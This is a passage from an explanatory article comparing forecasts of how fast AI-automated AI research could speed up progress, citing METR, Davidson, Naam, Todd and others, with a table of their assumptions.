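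Even with full automation, it is uncertain how fast progress would be. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate, from research based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Tom Davidson has suggested that capability could grow a thousandfold in a year. If he means effective compute, which had been growing about tenfold a year, that would be three years of progress in one. He and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that a software explosion would be faster than that.

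Some forecasts of how much AI would speed up progress appear to have been too low. According to the blogger thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. thezvi considers the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He concludes that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation and says the estimates could be wrong.

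The forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about the feedback and about the work AI can't yet do.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | Rapid progress, but no sudden explosion soon | The loop is far too weak to sustain itself |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No self-sustaining acceleration now, but possibly in the near future | The productivity gain per index point could keep rising |
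| METR | A significant risk that progress accelerates further | AI keeps making research faster, and no major bottleneck appears |
| Todd | Nearly full automation at Anthropic, plausibly by the end of 2027 | Recent growth in automation continues |
| Davidson | Possibly a thousandfold gain in one year, if AI can match top researchers | Millions of AI researchers can find enough useful improvements |

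Naam and Davidson both accept that AI helps to improve AI, but they disagree about whether the process would keep gaining speed. Naam thinks diminishing returns would weaken the feedback too much for an explosion. A change in the estimated threshold could therefore bring their forecasts closer together. If doubling the efficiency of AI adds more capability than Cunningham and colleagues assume, today's feedback loop may already be near the threshold. But if progress depends on ever larger training runs, as they warn it has in the past, even a much larger productivity gain might not be enough to reach it.

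Rapid AI progress could also matter even if it did not keep gaining speed. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. The pace METR estimates, two years' progress in one, is far short of an intelligence explosion.

The forecasts of full automation also depend on the direction of progress, meaning which skills improve. Most of the measured gains are on tasks with checkable answers, and METR was less certain how far the acceleration extended to broader, less clearly specified work. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Forecasters who expect practice on checkable tasks to improve research judgement have reason to extend the automation trend to nearly 100%. If judgement improves much more slowly than performance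 on those tasks, companies could automate most of their research and still wait for people to decide which experiments to run and which results to trust.
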